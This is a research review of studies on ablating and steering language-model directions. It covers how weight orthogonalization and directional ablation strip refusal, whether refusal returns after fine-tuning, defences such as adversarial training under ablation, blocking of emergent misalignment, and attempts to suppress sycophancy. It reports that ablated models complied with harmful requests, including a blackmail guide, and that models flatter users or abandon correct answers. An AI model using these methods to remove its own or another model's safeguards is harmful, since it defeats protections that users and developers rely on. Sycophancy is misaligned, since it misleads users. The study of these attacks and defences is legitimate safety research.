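Setting an activation to zero can correspond to very different doses. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, the activation at dose λ is a(λ) = 4 + 2λ, so zero activation corresponds to a dose of −2, which removes the evidence that the statement is true and goes past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, a(λ) = 4 − 2λ, so zero activation corresponds to a dose of 2, which exaggerates the signal already there.

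The same arithmetic applies to refusal, with harmful and harmless prompts in place of true and false statements. In Llama 3.2 3B, Dang and Ngo's first edit moved harmful activations only about halfway towards harmless ones. Setting the component along the direction to zero in this model amounts to a dose of about −0.07, but making a harmful prompt look harmless requires a dose of −1. Refusals that remain after zeroing might therefore be mistaken for compensation when the dose was too small.

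### What carries over to refusal

The numbers from the factual task do not apply to refusal. Ahmad and colleagues measured a verdict at a single token, while a refusal extends over a whole answer. In their models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. Refusal is more spread out, at least in OLMo-3 7B, where Reblitz-Richardson traced it to dozens of attention heads. The counterweights also appeared in the base versions of the four models, before any chat training, whereas models mostly learn to refuse during chat training. Refusal may therefore have fewer or weaker counterweights.

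The standard of evidence does carry over. A component that contributes more to refusal after an ablation has not necessarily been recruited by it. To show recruitment, an experimenter would have to reduce the refusal signal in steps and find a component whose contribution stays flat at first and then rises sharply. Marshall and colleagues set the component along r to a range of values, but they measured whether the models refused, not how individual model components responded. Prakash and colleagues measured individual features, but only before and after complete ablation, so their silent features could be either counterweights whose input rises gradually past a threshold or true backups.

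Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction sometimes weakened another in later layers, which is the opposite of compensation. The second direction behaved as if it were passing on the first one's signal. The directions they selected for independence barely changed. So far, then, the refusal directions found this way have not strengthened to replace an ablated one. Components that normally oppose refusal might still compensate, because the search was for directions that control refusal and would not have picked them out.

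The distinction between counterweights and backups also makes little difference to whether an edit has suppressed or excised a behaviour. In either case, the compensating component was in the model before the edit and remains afterwards, so the behaviour could return from it. The distinction does affect whether researchers can find the component in advance. A counterweight is already active in the unedited model, so they can measure its slope by changing the signal slightly, but they can detect a true backup only when most of the signal is gone.

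### Recovery later in the same answer

All of this happens while the model computes one token, but over a longer answer the model can also respond to the text that the edit made it produce. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models practical questions, such as how to organize a closet. At every token of the answer, they steered the model towards an unrelated topic by adding the vector of a sparse autoencoder feature. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that the models' first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

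Some answers began off topic, broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still active. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. Its first attempt, about standing, sitting and lying down, scored 0. It then said it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75, though this still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

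Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better than the first in about half of these, giving a recovery rate of 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all stayed below 1 per cent. No model restarted in any of 7,892 trials without steering, so the restarts were not part of the models' ordinary behaviour. The count misses answers that drift back to the question without an explicit restart. It is also unclear from these results whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models.

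McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model detects the steering or just notices that its text is off topic. They had the same model, without steering, continue from the opening of a steered answer. It tried to correct itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of these attempts improved the answer. When the model answered the same questions with steering throughout, it tried to correct itself in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of the attempts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections less frequent and less likely to help.

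A second control concerned what happens after a restart. Once an answer has returned to the question, the on-topic text could by itself keep the next tokens on topic. Using 447 recoveries, the team compared the relevance of three kinds of text that the model wrote under steering:

| Text written under steering | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
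| Answer after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening, which was as long as the corrected text, accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may give it more useful context than an ordinary opening, or that the act of correcting itself may engage other mechanisms. The comparison may also favour the corrected answers, because they count a restart as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first. The corrected texts therefore seem to come from successful cases, while the continuations of on-topic openings include failures.

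Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to recovery. The team identified 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while setting random features of similar activity to zero gave a rate of 4.2 per cent. Most recoveries therefore did not depend on the 26 features, and about half of these features were not more active on off-topic text. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a larger effect, raising the recovery rate to 14.8 per cent.

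These experiments added irrelevant topics to answers, such as a passage about body positions in an explanation of probability. They did not suppress a disposition such as refusal. A model has less reason to correct itself in that case, because a compliant answer to a harmful request fits the question and conflicts only with the model's training to refuse. McKenzie and colleagues also excluded features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognize the effects of such steering as abnormal. One example they give of such a label is that the assistant should reject the user's request diplomatically, which is close to the behaviour that a refusal edit targets. They leave steering on safety-relevant concepts to future work.

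### Refusal during and after the chain of thought

Reasoning models give refusal more chances to return because they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* first examined when refusal is determined in unedited models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated up to five chains of thought and up to five final answers from each chain. They scored compliance from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer.

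In all four models, answers varied more between different chains of thought than within the same chain, so the models had not settled whether to refuse before they began to reason. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation of the scores for one prompt fell from 0.212 to 0.108 when the chain of thought was held fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse.

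In the Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning could be enough to determine the decision. On prompts where different chains of reasoning led to different decisions, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could produce average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually during the reasoning. The researchers suggest that models trained by imitation may copy the form of deliberation without its function, but the models also differed in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

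These results show that refusal depends partly on text the model has generated. But an active directional ablation also removes the component along r at each of these new tokens, so the text could bring back a refusal only by influencing later tokens in some other way. The researchers tested full directional ablation on 487 prompts, using two refusal directions for each model, one derived from the end of the prompt and the other from the chain of thought.

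| | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after ablation, with either direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5–7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5–8.5% |
| Llama model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 0.4–10.1% |
| Qwen model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 29.8% | 3.9–4.1% |

The extra reasoning evidently did not restore refusal in most cases. The edit was less complete on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B reached average compliance scores of only 0.50 to 0.60. Some of this shortfall comes from broken outputs rather than refusals, because the researchers scored unfinished answers as 0. With one of the two directions, about 40 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs on these prompts never finished, sometimes because the reasoning looped or turned into gibberish. The ablated models also typically lost 5 to 30 per cent of their scores on harmless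 reasoning tests. Counting every failure to comply as a refusal would therefore overestimate how well the model compensates.

The study scored final answers as a whole, so it does not show how often refusal returned partway through and then prevailed, or returned and gave way again. Its published examples include the second pattern, with edited models remarking in their reasoning that a request might be illegal or unethical and then answering it. Qwen3-8B opened its final answer to a request about blackmail by noting that blackmail is illegal in many places, but supplied a guide anyway. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the edit, so they do not show how common the pattern is. They do show that, while the ablation is active, a model can state that a request involves something illegal without returning to refusal.

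## Whether further training rebuilds the behaviour

Further training changes a model's weights, so it can rebuild a behaviour that the edited model could no longer produce. Developers often train released models further for purposes unrelated to the edit, so the behaviour may return unintentionally.

### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues took the five models from which they had ablated refusal by weight orthogonalization and trained them further in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They used 262,144 instructions with answers from OpenOrca, a public dataset, and estimated that about 0.1 per cent of the answers (roughly 260) were refusals. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.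 The reward model gave harmful answers low scores, so RLHF also favoured refusal, but only on the few harmful prompts in the data.

The team measured refusals at each stage, and also put the unedited models through the supervised fine-tuning as a control.

| Refusal rate | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
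| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

Supervised fine-tuning undid about two thirds of the edit's effect on average, while RLHF undid almost none. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of training methods, because the two runs used different data and settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was ten times lower in RLHF. RLHF also reinforces only what the model itself writes, so it has few refusals to reinforce in a model that refuses 6 per cent of harmful requests.

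The control shows that the fine-tuning did not make unedited models refuse less. After identical training, the edited models still refused 33 percentage points less often than the unedited ones, so part of the edit's effect survived. The control is weak evidence on whether the training can teach refusal, because four of the five unedited models already refused nearly everything. The refusal rate of the fifth, SOLAR, rose from 60 to 79 per cent. Training did not fully reverse the edit in SOLAR. The edited version returned to 62 per cent, close to the original model's rate, but this was 17 points below the unedited version after the same training.

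About 260 refusals among 262,144 examples is a small amount of training, which suggests that the edit had only suppressed refusal. However, Glass and colleagues did not use the same examples to train a comparable model that had never learned to refuse. Their results therefore give a rough idea of C, the training needed to restore the behaviour, but not of the baseline C₀, the training needed to teach it to such a model.

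The results also varied widely between models. Qwen and SOLAR, the two models that received a tuned fraction of the edit instead of the full one, recovered the most refusal. A partial edit leaves some of the refusal signal in place, which may make refusal easier to restore, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

### A comparison with brevity

The team also made the models' answers shorter, by strengthening a direction associated with brief answers:

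W' = W + a·rrᵀW.

On prompts that asked for a brief summary, the edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The average was 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF. Unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after RLHF, so RLHF alone does not explain the short answers.

OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that directly oppose brevity. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit's survival depends on how strongly the training data oppose it. The brevity results for individual models fit this less well than the average does. All three Llama models stayed about as brief as the edit had made them, or became briefer, but SOLAR went from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly above its original 126.5. Glass and colleagues don't report how brief unedited models are after supervised fine-tuning, so OpenOrca itself may have pushed SOLAR towards longer answers.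 A direct test of their explanation would vary the share of refusals in otherwise identical data, which they say remains to be done.

### The vector recovery ratio

Training could have restored refusal simply by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the weights before the edit (W), after the edit (W') and after further training (W''). The vector recovery ratio measures how much of the length of rᵀW, the row that the edit discards, has come back:

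ρ = (‖rᵀW''‖ − ‖rᵀW'‖) / (‖rᵀW‖ − ‖rᵀW'‖).

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A ratio of 0 means the row is as short as the edit left it, and a ratio of 1 means it has regained its original length. After a full edit, rᵀW' is zero, so ρ is the new length divided by the original length.

Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, the ratio ρ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. Even after the supervised fine-tuning that restored most refusals, ρ averaged 0.010. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not have a significantly higher ρ.

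Because ρ depends only on lengths, Glass and colleagues also calculated how much of the edit the training had cancelled. The most it cancelled was 0.79 per cent, and the average was 0.09 per cent. In the six runs that began with a full edit, the cosine between the newly learned row and the original averaged 0.071, so the two were nearly orthogonal. They infer that training restored refusals through other pathways rather than by undoing the edit.

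### Does a small ratio imply a new route?

These measurements show that training did not put the old weights back, but refusal could still run along r again, because different weights can write along the same direction. In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8), the original matrix had rᵀW = (3, 2), and the edit set this row to (0, 0). Suppose further training changes it to (0.02, −0.03). The new row is one hundredth as long as the original, so ρ = 0.01, and the two rows are orthogonal. The edit looks intact by both measures even though the layer writes along r again.

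Such a small row might have a large effect if it responds to the right inputs. Let Δ be the difference between a layer's average internal vector z on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The layer's contribution to the difference in the refusal signal is

(rᵀW)Δ = ‖rᵀW‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos(rᵀW, Δ).

Suppose the old row had length 100, Δ has length 10, and the cosine between them was 0.02, so the old contribution was 20. A new row of length 1 that points exactly along Δ contributes 10, so a recovery ratio of 0.01 would restore half the signal. These numbers are invented, and the real cosines would have to be measured. But the ratio alone can't show whether training has rebuilt the behaviour, because it averages over everything a layer might write along r, most of which may have nothing to do with harm.

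Training also tends to produce changes of this kind. In plain gradient descent, one token position in a training example changes W by −ηgzᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. The row along r therefore changes by −η(r·g)zᵀ, which is a multiple of z. Over many examples, the row accumulates the internal vectors of inputs for which a component along r would reduce the error. If some of these inputs are harmful requests answered with refusals, the new row will produce a component along r on harmful requests. The optimizer that Glass and colleagues used rescales each entry of the update, so this holds only approximately in their experiment.

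Their own data show that training did act on the edited direction, r. Relative to what the original weights wrote along each direction, the weights changed 2.9 times as much along r as along random directions. But this is not good evidence that refusal returned along r, because in the refusal-ablated models the ratio was higher after RLHF (4.1) than after supervised fine-tuning (2.5), even though refusals hardly returned after RLHF.

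The measurements also cover only two types of matrix, the ones that write each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs to the stream. Training might instead have changed how later layers read the stream, for example by making them more sensitive to a weak signal. In Qwen and SOLAR, the edit had left some of the component along r, so greater sensitivity might have been enough to bring refusals back.

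Glass and colleagues hypothesise that r no longer controls refusal, but they say they did not trace the new pathway. The most direct test would be to ablate r again, at every layer, in the retrained models. If refusals disappeared, refusal would still depend on r. If they persisted, and ablating r had no more effect than ablating a random direction, the models would have learned to represent refusal differently.

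A second measurement would compare the component along r on harmful and harmless prompts, before the edit and after retraining. The full edit sets this component to zero for every prompt, so in the three Llama models any difference between harmful and harmless prompts after retraining must come from the retraining. Researchers could also compute a new difference-in-means vector from each retrained model. Ablating this vector would show whether refusal depends on a single direction again, and its cosine with r would show whether that direction is close to the old one.

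None of these tests would show whether the models needed r to recover. Testing that would require repeating the fine-tuning with r ablated throughout. If refusals returned just as quickly, the models could recover without r, even if they used it when it was available.

### Reuse of existing circuits

Training may connect parts that already exist in a model, so the model need not build a new route. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) observed this in very small two-layer transformers in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. Each input contained four short strings with answers and a fifth without. Within an input, the answer was either always the string's first token or always its last, and the model had to work out which. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to output a special refusal token for one of the two rules.

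The order of the original training affected which circuits the models used. Models that saw both rules equally often throughout handled both through the attention part of the second layer, while those that saw mostly one rule at first used attention mainly for one rule and the feed-forward part mainly for the other.

To locate refusal, the researchers took activations from an input that a model refused and copied them, one component at a time, into a run on a matching input that followed the other rule. In models with a shared pathway, copying the attention part's input made the model refuse, while copying the feed-forward part had no effect. In models with separate pathways, both parts contributed. Refusal depended on the components that had been most important for the original tasks. In the shared-pathway models, at least early in fine-tuning, refusal also spread to inputs that followed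 the rule the models were supposed to keep applying.

This makes it plausible that a retrained chat model would recover refusal through existing parts. But the small models had never refused anything before, so the parts they reused were not left over from an earlier refusal mechanism. If an edited chat model also reused existing parts, that would therefore not show that the edit had left refusal dormant. Bruijns and colleagues also say it is unclear how far their results extend to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

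### Training a model to refuse while the direction is ablated

The models in Glass and colleagues' experiment could write along r again. Some defences against ablation prevent this by deleting the refusal direction while the model is trained to refuse. If the model still learns to refuse, it must be using something other than that direction.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, fine-tuned three chat models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. In a random share of the training steps on harmful requests, they ablated the refusal direction at every layer. Because training can change the direction, they recomputed it every few steps from fresh samples of harmful and harmless requests. The finished models run without ablation in normal use.

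The method came from the observation that four kinds of jailbreak prompt shifted the activations against the refusal direction. When the team reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A model that can refuse without this component should therefore resist both ablation and many jailbreaks.

The table gives the attack success rate with the refusal direction ablated. As a control, the team fine-tuned the same models on the same data without ablation.

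| Attack success under ablation | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Training Llama on more examples of refusal made little difference, so its gain came from the ablation during training. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone cut the attack success rate by about half. The retrained Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of requests without any attack, so the ablation attack added fewer than three percentage points. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.9 to 65.2.

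Ablation still affected how the retrained Llama wrote. The model often opened in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then refused. The old direction seems to have still had some influence on the opening words, even though it no longer determined whether the model refused.

Some jailbreaks also continued to work, including strings of characters that pushed the model into answering in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues point out that the harmless instructions they used to compute the direction contained little text like this, and they recommend using more varied instructions. A model can thus still refuse after losing a direction computed from one kind of text, but fail to refuse when it answers in another kind.

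*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) computes one direction before training and keeps it fixed, because a direction recomputed during training was unstable and often failed the two usual tests, addition and ablation. Other researchers, Coalson and Hong, later ablated different directions in a Llama 3 8B model trained this way. After ablation of a difference-in-means vector, the model complied with 16 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 92 per cent for the original model. For a direction optimized by gradient descent, the figures were 37.5 and 93 per cent. Training a model to refuse without one fixed direction evidently gives it partial protection against ablation of others.

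### Longer refusals

Another defence changes the text of the refusals instead of manipulating activations. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal depends so heavily on one direction because most refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer answers to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each answer gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three chat models on these answers and 5,711 ordinary instruction-response pairs.

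After fine-tuning, they computed new candidate refusal directions from each model and removed the one whose deletion reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70 per cent of answers coherent. Reusing the original model's direction would have been a much weaker test, because fine-tuning could have made the removal ineffective just by shifting the direction slightly.

| Refusal rate | Ordinary model, before and after orthogonalization | Model with longer refusals, before and after |
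|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models, but by at most about 9 in the retrained ones. It also did more damage to the retrained models' general abilities. The retrained Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the ordinary Llama lost less than one point. Coherence stayed at 100 per cent in every ordinary model but fell to 89.1 per cent in the retrained Llama and 96.2 per cent in the smaller retrained Qwen. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that training on the longer answers spread refusal over many dimensions and entangled it with general abilities.

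A simpler explanation also fits the results: the decision to refuse may form only after the answer begins. A model trained on these answers gives a neutral overview before it declines, so the activations at the end of the prompt may not contain that decision. The candidate directions all came from positions in the prompt. If the decision forms later, a single vector computed just before the refusal sentence might still disable refusal. Testing such a vector would distinguish a distributed mechanism from a late one.

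The scoring could also favour the new models. A language model judged whether each answer was safe, so the answers scored as safe may include deflections, such as harmless overviews that stop before giving any instructions but never refuse. The study also lacks a group of models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Such a group would probably matter, because in Yu and colleagues' control, ordinary refusal training alone made Gemma's refusals considerably harder to disable.

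### Removing every known direction in turn

Coalson and Hong, who described refusal in current models as fail-open, wanted to give a model several independent mechanisms for refusing. In each round of training, they search the current model for a refusal direction by gradient descent, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse harmful requests while they ablate every direction on the list. On harmless requests, they ablate nothing and train the model to keep its original answers. The next round starts with a search for whatever the model has learned to use instead.

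The directions on the list need not be orthogonal, so removing each separately could leave something behind. Take r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation h = (1, 0). Its components along the two directions are 1 and 0.6. Subtracting 1 × r₁ and 0.6 × r₂ gives (−0.36, −0.48), which still has a component along both. Coalson and Hong avoid this by finding orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space as the list. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the ablation is

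h' = h − QQᵀh,

which removes the whole space at once. In the example, the two directions span the entire plane, so h' is zero.

They ran ten rounds and examined Llama 3 8B in most detail. When they added the directions one at a time on harmless requests, five of the ten lowered the compliance rate below 80 per cent and three lowered it below 10 per cent, so several could each cause refusals on their own. When they ablated all ten together on harmful requests, the attack success rate rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. For comparison, they trained a second model, ablating only the newest direction in each round. This model also acquired several directions that could cause refusal, but its attack success rate rose to 97 per cent as they ablated more of them.

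The comparison is strong evidence that blocking all the known directions at once changes what a model learns. When earlier directions remained available, training produced new ones, but refusal still depended on the old ones. Adding directions could cause refusals in both models, so only the ablation revealed the difference.

The 1 per cent result is harder to interpret as evidence about the ten directions. The last round trained the model to refuse with all ten ablated, so the test repeats the training conditions on new prompts. The model can still refuse under these conditions, which means it has some means of refusing other than the ten directions. But the result does not show that each direction could sustain refusal of harmful requests on its own. Testing that would require ablating the other nine, along with whatever further mechanism the last round produced.

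The activations support the same conclusion. The first five directions were clearly active on harmful requests, but the last five had cosines of about zero with the activations. Deleting the last five removes almost nothing, so once the first five are gone, the model must refuse through something the search did not capture. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model a non-linear mechanism, which a search for single directions would miss.

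The directions from different rounds persisted in the finished models. In Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models, seven or eight of them were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, though some of the differences were very small. Jailbreak prompts weakened the first five directions in Llama unevenly, by 10 to 58 per cent, and no attack suppressed all five.

Searching for new directions in the finished models is a more demanding test. In Llama 3 8B, ablating a new difference-in-means vector unlocked none of the harmful requests, but ablating a newly optimized direction unlocked 17 per cent. In the three other models tested, ablating an optimized direction unlocked at most 1.5 per cent. Ablating one direction can therefore still disable some of Llama's refusals after ten rounds of training.

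The model also gave harmful answers in 83.5 to 87.5 per cent of cases when Coalson and Hong started its answer with the first few tokens of a compliant response. Their other models mostly resisted this. Spreading refusal over several directions does not protect a model whose refusal depends largely on how its answer begins.

A model can also become resistant to ablation without being ablated during training. One comparison method fine-tunes a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Llama 3 8B trained this way complied with only 2 per cent of harmful requests after a difference-in-means vector was ablated, and with 16 per cent after an optimized direction was ablated. However, it also complied with only 26 per cent of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, compared with 92 per cent for the model trained in rounds. If a model refuses almost anything that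 looks suspicious, the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may no longer identify what controls refusal. Studies of resistance to ablation therefore also need to report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Blocking a direction so that a behaviour is never learned

Developers can also ablate a direction during training to prevent a behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer identifies a direction for an unwanted concept and removes it from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model learns the intended task without using that concept. The developer stops ablating the direction once fine-tuning ends. Preventative steering has the same aim, but adds a vector during training instead of removing one.

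A common test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from the residual stream at every step of such a fine-tuning run. Broad misalignment fell to zero. Removing a random set with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 per cent, almost exactly the rate when nothing was removed. This control is imperfect because the random set was not matched for how much of the model's activity it carried. Adding the chosen directions to an unmodified model also produced broad misalignment, and adding them more strongly produced more of it.

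Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect. A plausible reason is that the original weights already wrote along these directions, so training could strengthen the signal by changing the inputs to those weights. This is another reason for caution about Glass and colleagues' inference, because it shows that restricting weight changes along a direction does not necessarily stop a behaviour that depends on it. In their fully orthogonalized models, no output matrix wrote along r before further training, but the partial edits to Qwen and SOLAR left weights that did.

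Blocking a direction may prevent emergent misalignment even if models can learn to refuse along new directions, because the training data require different things. In emergent misalignment, the data reward only the narrow behaviour, and the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of one way of learning it. If that way is blocked, the model can learn the narrow behaviour in another way that doesn't produce the broad misbehaviour.

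A toy model illustrates this. Let the output on the training task be

y = 3a + b,

where a and b both start at zero, the target is y = 10, and only a causes misbehaviour elsewhere. Gradient descent changes a three times as fast as b, because a has three times the effect on the output. It ends at a = 3 and b = 1, with the misbehaviour as a side effect. If a is held at zero, training ends at b = 10. The model then performs the task equally well without misbehaving, although learning takes about ten times as many steps of the same size. Nothing pushes it to find another route to the misbehaviour, because the misbehaviour never reduced the error by itself.

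Refusal is the opposite case, because OpenOrca contains actual refusals and a model can reproduce those answers only by refusing. Any change to the model that lowers the error on them therefore brings back some of the behaviour. Ablating r throughout such training would probably slow the return of refusals without preventing it. Coalson and Hong's procedure depends on this. In every round they blocked all the directions they had found, and the model still learned to refuse because it could not fit the training data otherwise.

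In the toy model, the alternative route has no side effects. In a real model, other features may contribute to both the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour, only more weakly. They would grow slowly at first and matter more as training continued. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Its method discourages a model from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six kinds of training data without harming performance on the intended task. However, the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning. The paper presents evidence that it had moved to other features or layers, and modifying the block restored only part of the protection. A block that works at the end of a short training run may therefore fail in a longer one, even when the data never directly reward the unwanted behaviour.

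## Suppressing sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to define than refusal. Refusals tend to look alike, and developers can say in advance which requests a model should refuse. Sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's false claim, flattering the user, and abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. It also overlaps with behaviour users need, since a good assistant agrees with people who are right.

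*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a changed answer as sycophancy only if the model goes from correct to incorrect, and treats the reverse change as desirable. The distinction matters because a model may reply "You're right, I made a mistake" in either case. If the question is 18 − 12, this reply is sycophantic when the model first said 6 and the user insisted on 5, but it is a proper correction when the model first said 5 and the user proposed 6.

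An edit that makes a model stubborn can look like a success if researchers count only how often the model abandons a correct answer. A model might give way in 60 of 100 disputes where it was right and in 80 of 100 where it was wrong. Halving both rates would cut the sycophantic replies to 30, but the model would then defend 60 of its 100 errors instead of 20. Matters of opinion have no correct answer to check against, so benchmarks usually measure how often the model sides with the user, including cases where it would have held that view anyway.

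### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to steer sycophancy. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their views and asks for the model's opinion. They followed each question once with the letter of the answer that matches the user's views and once with the other letter. They averaged the difference between the activations at those letters to get a sycophancy vector, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every token of the model's answer.

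For the test, Llama 2 7B answered 50 new multiple-choice questions and 50 open-ended ones. GPT-4 rated the open-ended answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10.

| Llama 2 7B | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the sycophantic option | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Average sycophancy of open-ended answers (0–10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

Although the vector was computed from single answer letters, it also changed free text: adding it raised sycophancy and subtracting it lowered it. However, the unsteered model scored only 0.58 out of 10, which left little sycophancy to suppress, so the experiment is better evidence about raising sycophancy than about suppressing it. In the multiple-choice tests, oddly, the sycophantic option became less likely whether the vector was added or subtracted. The same happened in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the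 probability fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. Some of the drop after subtraction may therefore come from disturbing the model. Steering with random vectors of the same length could have tested this.

Ordinary training carried over less well to open-ended answers. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model to choose the non-sycophantic options, the probability of the sycophantic option fell from 0.69 to 0.29, but the open-ended score stayed at 0.58. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model lowered that score to 0.42. In the 13B model, steering modestly reduced the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, from 0.63 to 0.58, and slightly raised it on TruthfulQA, from 0.60 to 0.62.

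### Do the forms of sycophancy have separate directions?

One vector labelled "sycophancy" may mix several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used nine sets of arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained exaggerated praise. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from activations at the end of the reply.

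In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by the middle layers, then partly recovered in later ones. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both. Four other models showed a similar pattern. The network thus represents the two kinds of agreement differently, even though both repeat the user's claim. But part of this difference may concern truth in general, since sycophantic agreement in these data always ends in a false statement and genuine agreement in a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

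Steering along the sycophantic-agreement vector changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers of Qwen3 30B, while the larger of the two other behaviours' changes averaged 1.0 point. But these experiments increased sycophancy. The model hardly ever agreed with false claims about things it knew, so there was little to suppress.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested suppression on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the model agreed with false claims 49.8 per cent of the time. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 45.3 per cent, and genuine agreement from 6.2 to 6.0 per cent. The edit was selective but weak, and genuine agreement started so low that it could not have fallen by many percentage points. The data contained no praise, so we can't tell from them whether a model that agrees less still flatters as much.

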